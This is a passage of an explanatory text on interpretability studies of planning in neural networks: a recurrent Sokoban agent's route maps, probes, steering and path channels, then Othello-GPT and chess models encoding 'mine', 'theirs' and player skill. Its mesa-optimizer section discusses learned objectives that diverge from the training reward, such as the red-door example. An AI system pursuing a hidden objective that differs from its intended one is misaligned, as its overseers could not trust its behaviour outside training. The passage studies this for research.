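Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. They argued that a definition based on internal mechanism might exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from limited data and do better with more time.

The agent met all of these expectations. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of unseen levels, compared with 96% for a large ResNet, a deep network without memory. It had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by 3.5% on levels with seven, compared with 34% for an earlier agent with an explicit model of the game. When the researchers trained on only 10,000 levels, the agent did 6.5% worse on new levels than on familiar ones, while a version with one layer and one tick did 33.5% worse.

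The researchers tested the effect of extra computation time by blocking the agent's moves for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board stayed the same while the agent's memory kept updating. This raised the success rate by about 5% on "medium" levels, which a weaker agent had failed in ten attempts. A recurrent network without a board-shaped memory did not benefit.

These results show that the extra updates help, but not how. An agent that relied on a large set of rules of thumb instead of planning might also need several updates to settle on an answer. To tell the two apart, researchers had to examine the agent's memory.

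### A map of arrows

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent, which solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They looked for two concepts at every square. One was the direction of the next box push, as in the probe described earlier, and the other was the direction from which the agent will next enter the square. Each concept's value is one of four directions or "never".

Both concepts depend on the agent's own behaviour. The researchers could label a board only after running the agent to the end of the level, and an agent that played differently would have produced different labels. In the chess puzzles, by contrast, the labels matched both the best third move and Leela's own third move.

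Besides the 160-weight probes for single squares, the researchers trained larger ones that read a 3×3 patch and have 1,440 weights. Because the right answer for most squares is "never", plain accuracy would be misleading. They therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of a probe's predictions of a given answer that are right, with recall $R$, the share of the true cases it finds:

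$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro F1 is the average of this score over the five answers. A probe that always answered "never" would score about 0.2. The averages below are calculated from the scores Bush and colleagues give for each answer.

| Probe reads from | Agent's next entry, one square | Agent's next entry, 3×3 | Next box push, one square | Next box push, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board (baseline) | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
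| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

A wider view helps the baseline much more than it helps the probes on the agent, so the agent seems to store most of the information about a square at that square. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected paths for the agent and routes from boxes to targets.

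The baseline is weak, though. On a single square, it uses only that square's current contents, while the agent's activations can contain information from the whole board. The gap therefore shows that the agent has gathered and combined information from across the board, but not how much calculation this took.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained another copy of the agent and tested similar probes on the hardest standard levels. Their probe for box movements used all three layers and predicted at least 90% of moves 50 steps before they happened. In chess, the evidence of look-ahead in Leela was already weak at the seventh move. But Sokoban has no opponent whose replies could change the plan, and many of those 50 steps may just carry out a few decisions about where the boxes should go.

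The arrows also leave out the order of events. Bush and colleagues trained probes with 10,240 weights on the agent's entire memory at one layer to predict its action one to ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board. The agent's plan therefore appears to specify routes but not the timing of moves. To act on it, the agent must still work out which route to follow first.

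### What the agent gains from extra time

To see what changes during the extra updates, Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and read the map after each tick. The scores for both concepts rose in all three layers. This shows only that the map became a better forecast of what the agent went on to do, but since the agent solves nearly all ordinary levels, it usually also means that the plan got better.

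The agent needed more time on levels with longer corridors. The researchers made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths: 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. To solve at least half the levels of each length, the agent needed zero, one, two and three extra steps respectively, or about one more step for every four additional squares.

In five published examples with the longest corridor, the map at first showed the agent pushing the near box onto the near target. A path then grew backwards from the box at the far end. Once the path reached the entrance, the planned push changed direction and the near box moved out of the way.

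Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar effect on standard medium levels, where six extra steps raised the success rate by a net 4.7%. The agent newly solved 6.9% of the levels and newly failed 2.2%. On the levels that it solved only with the extra time, it had pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without it. As in the corridors, the extra time seems to help mainly by preventing an early push that looks good but makes the level unsolvable.

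### Walking in circles

The agent sometimes creates such delays itself. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it would walk in a loop back to its starting square without touching a box, which they called pacing. Their version of the game deducts 0.1 points for each step, so a loop that achieves nothing lowers the agent's reward. Yet the agent still paced after two billion steps of training, and the researchers counted 13,702 loops on the medium levels.

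Most loops begin within the first five steps, when a hasty push can do the most harm. On hard levels, the F1 score of the box map was 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at the same moments in other levels where the agent was not pacing. The score improved by 0.96 points per step during loops, compared with 0.60 elsewhere. The agent therefore tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster than usual while it paces.

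If the agent gains time by pacing, giving it that time in another way should make the loops unnecessary. Six extra steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early loops. In another test, the researchers held the agent still when it was about to begin a loop, for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more.

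To find out whether training rewards pacing, Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the agent with an additional action, standing still. The penalty for moving remained 0.1 points, and the penalty for standing still was between 0.05 and 0.1, depending on the version. They reasoned that an agent that paces to gain time should learn to wait instead when waiting has a smaller penalty, without spending more time on delay overall. As predicted, the agents stood still more often when the penalty for it was smaller, while the total number of steps in loops, counting the waits, stayed about the same.

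This is good evidence that the agent gains more from the delay than it loses, and that the walking itself is incidental. The researchers think a minority of loops are accidents, since some remained even when the agent had plenty of time. A more direct test would prevent both the loops and the waiting, and measure how many more levels the agent fails.

The agent may pace simply because an unfinished map doesn't strongly favor any direction, rather than because it is checking whether it is ready to act. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a loop reached an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes. The probe tested only for being in a loop, however, so the agent could still represent its plan as unfinished.

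### Steering the agent onto the longer route

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent uses the map. They designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 25 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long path. They then reflected and rotated the levels to expand each set to 200. Without interference, the agent takes the shorter option.

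The researchers steered the agent with the probes' weights. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to the agent's memory along the short route. They also added the vector for one direction to the square at the start of the long route, until the agent had moved onto that square or pushed the box off it. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar length to the same squares.

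| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely. For the agent's path at layer 3, the standard deviation over five attempts was 38 percentage points. Evidently, disturbing the memory along the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid that route. The probe vectors were much more reliable, especially at layer 3.

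The researchers edited only the first square of the long route, so the agent had to fill in the rest. In the published examples, the map they read after four steps showed a new plan along that route. Jenner's team had no such result for Leela.

Both sets of levels test whether the agent can be made to do something worse. Bush and colleagues also tried to help it in 200 levels like the corridor puzzles, none of which it solved without extra time. Adding an arrow into the corridor, or one that pushed the near box aside, let it solve some of them. The edits thus had much the same effect as extra time.

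Taufeeque and colleagues used a more demanding test, with 24,000 data points from hard levels. They changed the planned direction at the current square of the box or the agent, and checked whether the next movement followed. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they raised the probe's score for the new direction to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

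Here $h$ holds the activations and $p$ the probe's weights for that direction. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

Changing the box map worked in 49.3% of cases. Many failures involved pushes that would have trapped a box, so the researchers also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked without trapping a box. That figure was 82.5%, but this measure is more lenient because it allows three attempts. Once the researchers stopped intervening, the agent usually returned to a better plan.

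Taufeeque and colleagues succeeded in changing the agent's own planned direction in only 7.1% of cases, compared with up to 98.8% for Bush and colleagues. The levels probably explain much of the difference. In the two-path levels, both paths lead to the same boxes, so the agent can change its path without changing its plan for the boxes. In a hard level, a different step often conflicts with that plan. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent gives priority to the box map. They also edited only one square at a time, which left contradictory information on the other squares.

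The same experiments show why reading a plan isn't enough. A probe predicted which box the agent would move next with an F1 score of 74%, but editing what the probe read changed the agent's behaviour in only 5.5% of cases.

### Plans during training and in other agents

Bush and colleagues repeated their probing on snapshots taken every million steps during the first 50 million of 250 million training steps. Both concepts became readable early. The snapshots with higher probe scores also solved more additional medium levels when given five extra steps. This fits the idea that the agent uses the extra steps to improve its map, but many abilities develop together early in training, so the steering results are stronger evidence of cause.

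The three ticks per action are not essential. An agent with nine layers and one tick also represented both concepts, though only in its later layers, and it solved 94.2% of unseen levels. An agent with one layer and nine ticks solved 84.9% and gained little from extra time. The researchers could still read and change its plans.

Memory isn't essential for planning either. Bush and colleagues examined a 24-block ResNet, which computes everything afresh for each move. Probes for the box routes improved until about the tenth block and those for the agent's path until about the sixteenth, which suggests that the network computes the box routes first. Steering worked very well at the first block, even though probes were less accurate there. In a different ResNet, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Its map did not improve from one move to the next, as expected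 without memory. It solved 59% of medium levels, compared with 77% for their DRC agent.

The evidence outside Sokoban is much thinner. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC agent on Mini PacMan, in which the agent collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They found little sign of the concept that had described the agent's path in Sokoban. After trying alternatives, they had more success with a version limited to the next 16 steps. The decoded squares tended to form paths, often leading to a power pill or an edible ghost, but the decoding scores were fairly low. They suspect that these concepts only correlate with what the agent uses, and they report no steering experiments for this game.

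### Whether the agent meets the three conditions

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them. The probes provide good evidence that the Sokoban agent forms plans, if a map of routes counts as a sequence of actions. Steering shows that the map influences the agent's behaviour. The map also includes some prediction, since an arrow for a box describes an effect of the agent's future moves.

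The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists of examples rather than measurements. In one level, the map first shows a box going down a corridor where it would cut the agent off from another box, then shows a longer route. In another, it first shows two boxes going to the same target, then shows one of them going elsewhere. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the map changed in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a better route, it changed in three of five.

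Bush and colleagues built these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, and they don't report how often the agent drops bad plans in general. Taufeeque and colleagues found a level where the agent fails to drop a bad plan. It pushes one box onto a target, then removes it to make room for another, and repeats this indefinitely. They say such failures are rare, but a few successes and one failure aren't enough to judge how well the agent evaluates plans.

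Researchers could test whether the agent evaluates its plans on ordinary levels. They could use a conventional solver to mark each route in the agent's early maps as workable or not, then count how many of each kind remain until the agent acts on them. If the agent evaluates its plans, it should drop unworkable routes far more often than workable ones.

The two teams also describe the process differently. Bush and colleagues think it resembles a search that extends many routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues reserve the word "search" for generating several plans, estimating the value of each and choosing the best. They conclude, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't do this. A probe could read the agent's overall estimate of future reward almost perfectly, but they found no separate values for competing routes. The number of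 extra steps a level required was also only weakly related to how many positions a standard search program had to examine.

Both descriptions fit a process in which partial routes grow and some displace others, without the agent comparing complete plans. Probes alone can't show how one route displaces the others. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces the process to the network's weights, starting with individual channels that represent the tendency of a box or the agent to move in a particular direction.

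## How the Sokoban agent's weights build a plan

Probes showed that the Sokoban agent keeps a map of routes in its memory and acts on it, but they did not show how the network builds that map. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that probes weren't enough to work out the agent's algorithm, and they could not rule out that the agent relied on rules of thumb covering several steps. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and three co-authors later studied the same network by reading the plan from individual memory channels and then following the weights that connect those channels.

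### What the channels hold

The agent's memory holds 32 numbers per square in each of three layers, which makes 96 channels, each a grid the size of the board. The researchers watched the channels while the agent played and labelled them by hand.

| Group | Channels | What a channel in the group tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | squares from which the agent will push a box in one particular direction |
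| Agent movement | 10 | squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction |
| Combined plan | 29 | planned moves in several directions |
| Next action | 8 | the move the agent is about to make |
| Entities | 8 | mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | nothing the researchers could clearly identify |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. A "box right" channel, for example, is active at the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. There are usually several channels for each direction. Some represent a planned move with a negative value, and many store it a square or two away from the square where the move will happen.

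To check the labels, the researchers used linear regression to predict each channel's activations from 17 features. Five features describe the current board, such as the locations of empty targets, and 12 describe future moves. For the box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the real activations, but only 21% when the regression used just the current-board features. For the entity channels, the figures were 77% and 71%, which is consistent with these channels mostly tracking the current board.

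The unlabelled channels scored 40% with all the features and 16% with the present board alone, so they also seem to carry some information about future moves. The researchers describe them as not very useful. But these channels are unlabelled only because nobody has found a simple description of them, which weakens any claim that the network does not represent something.

Most path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and a few long-term ones cover steps 10 to 50. The agent needs both kinds because it may use the same square twice. Suppose it will first push a box right from a square and later push one down from the same square. The short-term "right" channel and the long-term "down" channel are both active there. Until the agent makes the first push, the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel. Then the suppression ends, and the later push moves from long-term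 to short-term memory. So the memory contains rough information about order, which was missing from the arrow maps that Bush and colleagues drew.

### Building a route

The following small level has two equally short solutions. B is the box, T the target, # a wall and a dot an empty square. The agent can push the box right twice and then down twice, or down twice and then right twice.

```
.  .  .  .  #
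.  B  .  .  #
.  .  #  .  #
.  .  .  T  #
#  #  #  #  #
```

The network uses small grids of weights called kernels. A kernel calculates a square's new value from the old values at that square and its neighbours. Its weights are the same everywhere on the board, so it can perform the same calculation at every square.

The first kernels take the board directly as input and mark short pieces of route. They activate each path channel near boxes and targets, working forward from a box in the channel's direction and backward from a target. In the example, they mark pushes right and down starting at the box, a push down from the square above the target, and a push right from the square to the target's left. The plan then grows from both ends, as Bush and colleagues had suspected from their maps.

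Other kernels extend these pieces. Write $r_{i,j}$ and $d_{i,j}$ for the activations of a "right" and a "down" channel at row $i$ and column $j$. In a much simplified form, one update changes the "right" channel by

$$\Delta r_{i,j} = a\,(r_{i,j-1} + r_{i,j+1}) + b\,(d_{i-1,j} + d_{i,j+1}) - n_{i,j} - g\,d_{i,j}$$

The term with $a$ continues a route in a straight line. If the plan includes a push to the right from the square on the left, the box will arrive at this square and can keep going. If the plan includes a push to the right from the square on the right, a push from this square will get the box there. The term therefore extends routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The term with $b$ does the same for turns. Because $a$ is larger than $b$, a route keeps going straight until something stops it.

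These weights link each push to the square where the box will end up, so they encode part of the rules of Sokoban. Nobody gave the agent a model of the game, but it learned part of one during training.

A kernel can extend a route by only one square at a time, but the network has many similar channels spread over three layers, so a route can grow by several squares between moves. On a 20×20 level, the routes reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

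The term $n_{i,j}$ stands for negative signals at walls, boxes and targets. Without them, the kernels would extend a route through a wall or past its target. In the example, the route extending right stops at the wall at the end of the row. The weaker turning term then determines its direction, and it joins the route growing upwards from the target.

### Dropping a failed route and choosing between good ones

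The extension kernels also pass on negative values, which lets the network abandon a route that hits a dead end. If the square above the target in the example were a wall, the route along the top would be blocked. The negative value there would spread back along the route, weakening it square by square until another route could replace it.

The researchers watched this happen on the 20×20 level. The route growing back from the target came to a junction, continued straight ahead, hit a wall, turned and hit another wall. Negative activation then spread back from the second wall and weakened the choice at the junction. The other branch became active and connected with the route growing from the box. When the researchers forced the activation at the second wall to be positive, the network did not backtrack, and its plan ran through the wall.

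They repeated this test on 512 levels, at moments when a planned move lost more than half its activation in one step and a neighbouring square had just been negative. Making that neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones. The researchers note that negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as avoiding pushes that would make the level unsolvable. The evidence for pruning is therefore stronger for moves further in the future.

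The last term in the formula, $-g\,d_{i,j}$, settles the choice between two good routes. At the box's square in the example, both "right" and "down" are active, and the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other. Suppose that each update multiplies a direction's activation by 1.5 and subtracts half of its rival's, and that values stay between 0 and 1:

$$d' = 1.5\,d - 0.5\,r, \qquad r' = 1.5\,r - 0.5\,d$$

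If "down" starts at 0.54 and "right" at 0.50, each update doubles the difference. After four updates the values are 0.84 and 0.20, and after the fifth they are 1 and 0. These numbers are an illustration, but the real network behaved similarly on a level with two equally good routes. Both routes began with similar activations, and within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. Removing the subtraction in the illustration also lets both values rise to 1.

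To act on the plan, the network copies each box route into the agent channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box it pushes. The agent channels then use their own extension kernels to link the agent to the box. Four "next action" channels pick out the move planned at the agent's current square, and four more spread that information across the whole board for the output layers to use. After the move, the new position of the agent or box cancels the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

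### Testing the channels

If the path channels hold the plan, the agent should solve fewer levels when those channels lose what they carried over from earlier moves. To test this, the researchers removed this memory from one group of channels at a time and measured how far the solve rate fell on medium levels.

| Channels without memory | Number of channels | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
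| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The random selection matters because there are more path channels than others, and losing more channels could do more damage regardless of what they contain. With equal numbers of each, losing the path channels still made about four times as much difference. However, the test concerns only memory. The network can recompute the targets' locations from the board at every step, so the entity channels could be essential even if losing their past contents does little damage.

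The researchers also edited the channels to change the agent's next move, as the earlier study had done with probes. For box movements, editing the channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the probes. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%.

The researchers attribute this to the probe also picking up channels that merely correlate with the plan. For example, one channel might hold the planned push while another is active at the target the box is heading for. A probe may use both, since both help predict the push. Steering with the probe's weights then puts part of the change into the second channel, where it might have no effect on the move or might disturb something else.

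This matters much more for the agent's path than for the boxes, where the gain was under four percentage points. Even the channel edits failed almost half the time on the agent's path, possibly because the box channels keep copying their own route back into the agent channels.

So far, AI agents doing research have also been better at reading a plan than at explaining it. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave groups of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms plans, without showing them the results of Bush and colleagues. On average, the groups rediscovered 75.8% of 11 findings from that study. They did best on the probing results and less well on interventions and on how plans develop, and they missed that the plan grows from both ends.

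### Larger boards and other networks

The agent had trained only on 10×10 boards, including the outer wall. It could solve the 20×20 level with the dead end, but not the same level enlarged to 30×30 or 40×40. It failed on the larger versions because activations in its channels faded as a route got longer, so the plan could not grow beyond about 10 to 15 squares. Solving the small training boards had not required stronger weights.

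The researchers therefore multiplied the weights that update and maintain the memory by 1.2, and the agent solved the 40×40 level. The same change raised the limit on a zigzag level from 15×15 to 25×25. With a factor of 1.4, the plan for the 40×40 level got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changed chaotically. (The original output layers accept only 10×10 boards, so on larger ones a small probe with 135 parameters chose the moves.)

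This result is hard to explain if the agent relies on a stock of whole-board patterns, because the 40×40 board has 16 times the area of any it saw in training. The researchers found the fault in the mechanism and fixed it with a single number. Their account is still incomplete, because strengthening only the kernels of the path channels, which are supposed to extend the routes, worked less well.

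Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed a similar structure. The researchers labelled the channels in these networks automatically, by testing how well each one predicted future moves. Using this method, they found an average of about 27 box channels and 7 agent channels across all five networks. Every network had short-term and long-term channels, as well as kernels that extend routes in both directions. Most also showed clear mutual suppression between directions, which appeared in the original network after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

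The kernels that show the ideal pattern are averages, and most individual kernels don't match it. The researchers also can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan it chooses. They haven't examined other architectures, so the ResNets that also plan in Sokoban may use a different method.

### Is the agent a mesa-optimizer?

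The researchers also claim that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, a term Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer because it searches for good network parameters. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, the network is a mesa-optimizer and the objective it uses in its search is its mesa-objective.

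An optimizer has to search for solutions itself, so good results alone don't make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but its designer did the searching for a shape that works. The distinction matters for safety because a mesa-objective can agree with the training reward during training and differ from it elsewhere. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent earns rewards for reaching doors, and all the doors in training are red. The agent may learn to look for red things, and would then ignore a blue door.

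*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* bases its claim on the parts of a standard search program, which needs a way to represent states, a model of which states can follow, a rule for what to explore next, and a value function to choose the final plan. The researchers find a counterpart for each in the Sokoban agent. The counterpart for the value function is the most contentious. They argue that the path activations serve this purpose, because information about whether a route is good or bad spreads along it, and the agent chooses the route with the strongest activation.

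They also found that this supposed value differs from the training reward, which penalises every step. The path channels don't record a route's length. In a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, they set the agent's memory so that both routes were two squares short of the target, and the agent chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter route was two squares short, it chose the shorter one. The agent therefore seems to favour whichever route is closer to completion. In normal play this is usually also the shorter route, because routes grow at a limited speed. The researchers regard this as a harmless case of a learned objective that differs from the reward.

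A critic can read the same experiment as evidence that the agent does not evaluate routes. A value function normally measures how good a plan is, separately from representing the plan. In the path channels, a single number represents "push right here" and is also supposed to represent that pushing right is good. If the winning activation counts as more valuable simply because it wins, then any network in which signals compete has a value function. Hubinger and colleagues note a similar triviality, that even a bottle cap "optimizes" the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

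Directions also compete only locally, suppressing each other at a single square, and nobody has found a score for a complete route. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had already doubted that the agent compares complete plans by their value. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for the newer study by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, is worded more cautiously than the paper and uses the phrase "sort of a value function". The slides also define a mesa-optimizer as an AI that optimizes a goal and was itself produced by an optimizer, leaving out the requirement that it explicitly represent its objective.

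An earlier result from the same line of research shows how easily a network can meet that looser definition. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that spreads positive values from the start and goal of a maze and negative values from its dead ends, until only the connecting path stays positive. The post calls this network "technically a learned optimizer", because it can connect any two points, but says that the network has too narrow a range of goals to teach us much about more capable systems. The Sokoban agent's task is much harder, but it spreads positive and negative values in a similar way.

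The researchers could reply that some standard search algorithms also lack a separate score. Breadth-first search, for example, extends all routes at the same speed and accepts the first one that reaches the goal. By the definition used here, which only requires comparing several lines, the Sokoban agent does search, at least on levels where two routes compete. There is also now better evidence that it evaluates its plans, because a dead end ahead weakens the moves that lead to it. The stronger claim is weakest on whether the agent explicitly represents an objective. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, so part of this disagreement is about what the word means.

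An experiment could partly settle whether path activations work as values or only register which route connects first. Researchers could train an agent on levels where the more valuable targets have a different colour. If the activations work as values, they should be stronger from the start along routes growing from a valuable target. Swapping the internal signals for the two kinds of target should also make the agent choose the other route, even though the board stays the same. If the activations only register which route connects first, the agent should choose the nearer target whatever it is worth.

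## How networks encode whose piece it is and how strong the player is

Sokoban has one player, so every route on the agent's map belongs to that player. A network for a two-player game has to distinguish the two sides, and any later move that researchers read from its activations belongs to one of them. How the network labels the sides therefore bears on whether such a move counts as the network's own.

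Leela's input labels each piece as the player's or the opponent's, so the network doesn't have to work out which side it is on. As Jenner and colleagues describe it, the input consists mainly of 12 grids of 64 squares, one for each type of piece belonging to the player (whoever is about to move) and one for each type belonging to the opponent. These grids don't record which of the two is White. The board's orientation also changes with each turn, so the player is always on the same side. If White is to move in one position, and Black is to move in its mirror image with the colours exchanged, Leela receives the same grids for both. A newer version of the input includes a number for whether Black is to move, but in their first experiments Monroe and colleagues saw no effect on performance from this and several other extra inputs.

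The "player" and "opponent" labels swap after every move. Before White sacrifices the knight on g6, White's knight and rook are the player's pieces. In the forward pass that chooses Black's reply, the pawn that captures the knight is the player's and the rook is the opponent's. In self-play, one network chooses the moves for both sides, so "player" can't mean Leela as opposed to someone else.

### "Mine" and "theirs" in Othello-GPT

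A network without such labels has to infer whose piece is whose. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of squares played so far, with no board, colours or rules. Even so, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time.

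Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. A probe with an extra, non-linear layer reduced the error to 1.7%. They concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network using the labels "mine" and "yours", relative to the player to move, instead of black and white. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75.0% for black and white.

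A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $m$ be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. With +1 for black and −1 for white, the disc's colour is

$$b = m\,t$$

If the network stores $m$ and $t$ separately, a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of them, and no weighted sum equals their product. Any weight on $m$ that helps when Black is to move hurts equally when White is to move. A non-linear probe can compute the product.

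Even the 75% is less impressive than it looks. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared probes on Othello-GPT with a baseline that uses only where each disc was placed, by which player and how long ago, ignoring later colour changes. This baseline gets about 80% of squares right. Garg's linear probe for black and white scored 74%, so it gives no evidence that the network tracks these changes. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

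Both teams also tested whether the network uses the information the probes read. They changed the network's internal record of one disc without changing the list of moves, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues did this by adding the probe's vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at every layer. The average number of errors per position, counting both missed legal moves and illegal moves predicted as legal, fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues' earlier, more complicated method had achieved 0.12, and it worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

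The network's attention heads fit the same account, since some attend only to the moves of the player whose turn it is and others only to the opponent's. The board record is only part of the mechanism, however. In late-game positions, Nanda and colleagues could often read the legal moves from an earlier layer than the one where they could read the complete board, so the network probably has a shortcut for nearly full boards. A single-layer version also encodes the board linearly but does not use that encoding to choose moves, according to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023).

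The failed linear probe and the successful one were applied to the same network. The first team had chosen a variable that seems natural to people watching a game, and Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" in this way. Researchers who fail to find a self-model with a probe may also have chosen the wrong variable. A later section covers other reasons a probe can fail.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) calls this way of encoding the board "egocentric", but Othello-GPT doesn't play for either side. It learned from random games, has no goal of winning, and predicts both players' moves. The researchers call the side whose turn it is "mine", though "next to move" would describe the variable equally well. The next section considers whether such an encoding could still be a minimal kind of self-representation.

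### An estimate of the players' skill

Human games contain evidence of the players' skill, unlike random games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained language models with 8 and 16 layers only to predict the next character in the text of 16 million Lichess games. Linear probes using the "mine" and "yours" labels identified the contents of 99.6% of squares on the larger model, compared with 74.7% on an untrained copy.

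A model that predicts human moves should do better if it can tell strong players from weak ones, so Karvonen also probed for skill. A first probe predicted White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35, with an average error of 150 points. This was weak evidence that the model encodes skill, because most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900 and a probe on an untrained network was off by only 215 points. Karvonen therefore switched to distinguishing players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model and 69.3% on the untrained copy.

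To change the estimate, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones, and used the difference as a steering vector. The steered models played 5,000 games in each setting against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300. The table gives their win rates, counting a draw as half a win.

| Model and start of the game | No steering | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
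|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The games with random openings show most clearly what the skill vector does. Twenty random moves look like very weak play, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The model apparently then predicts the kind of moves weak players would make. Adding the skill vector restores some of the playing ability the model already had.

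The skill being estimated is that of the people who played the recorded games, because their ratings supplied the labels. When the model plays Stockfish, its own moves enter the text and presumably affect the estimate, but nothing in the text marks them as its own. The estimate also differs from the model's actual strength, since a model can represent a player as stronger than itself. In games from the normal starting position, adding the skill vector helps only slightly. Karvonen suggests this is because the average rating in the training games, 1690, already exceeds what the model can achieve.

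### Maia, where strength is an input

The Maia networks imitate human players at a chosen rating, mistakes included, so they receive the players' strength instead of having to infer it. Monroe and colleagues built the latest version, Maia-3, which predicts the move a person actually played 57.1% of the time. It encodes a rating $k$ as a mixture of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000:

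$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}$$

The network encodes a player's rating as a mix of two vectors, one for weak play and one for strong play. A rating of 1500, for example, is 70% of the weak vector and 30% of the strong one. The network receives one such code for the player and another for the opponent. Each code is the same at every square, as *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) confirms in describing a later network with this design.

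The stated rating can vary while the weights stay fixed. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used this to find out which layers matter at which strength. Litman removed each of the 128 attention heads in an eight-layer Maia-3 in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the score of a given move changed. If $M_\ell$ is the sum of the absolute changes for all heads in layer $\ell$, the average depth of the heads that matter is

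$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, M_\ell}{\sum_\ell M_\ell}$$

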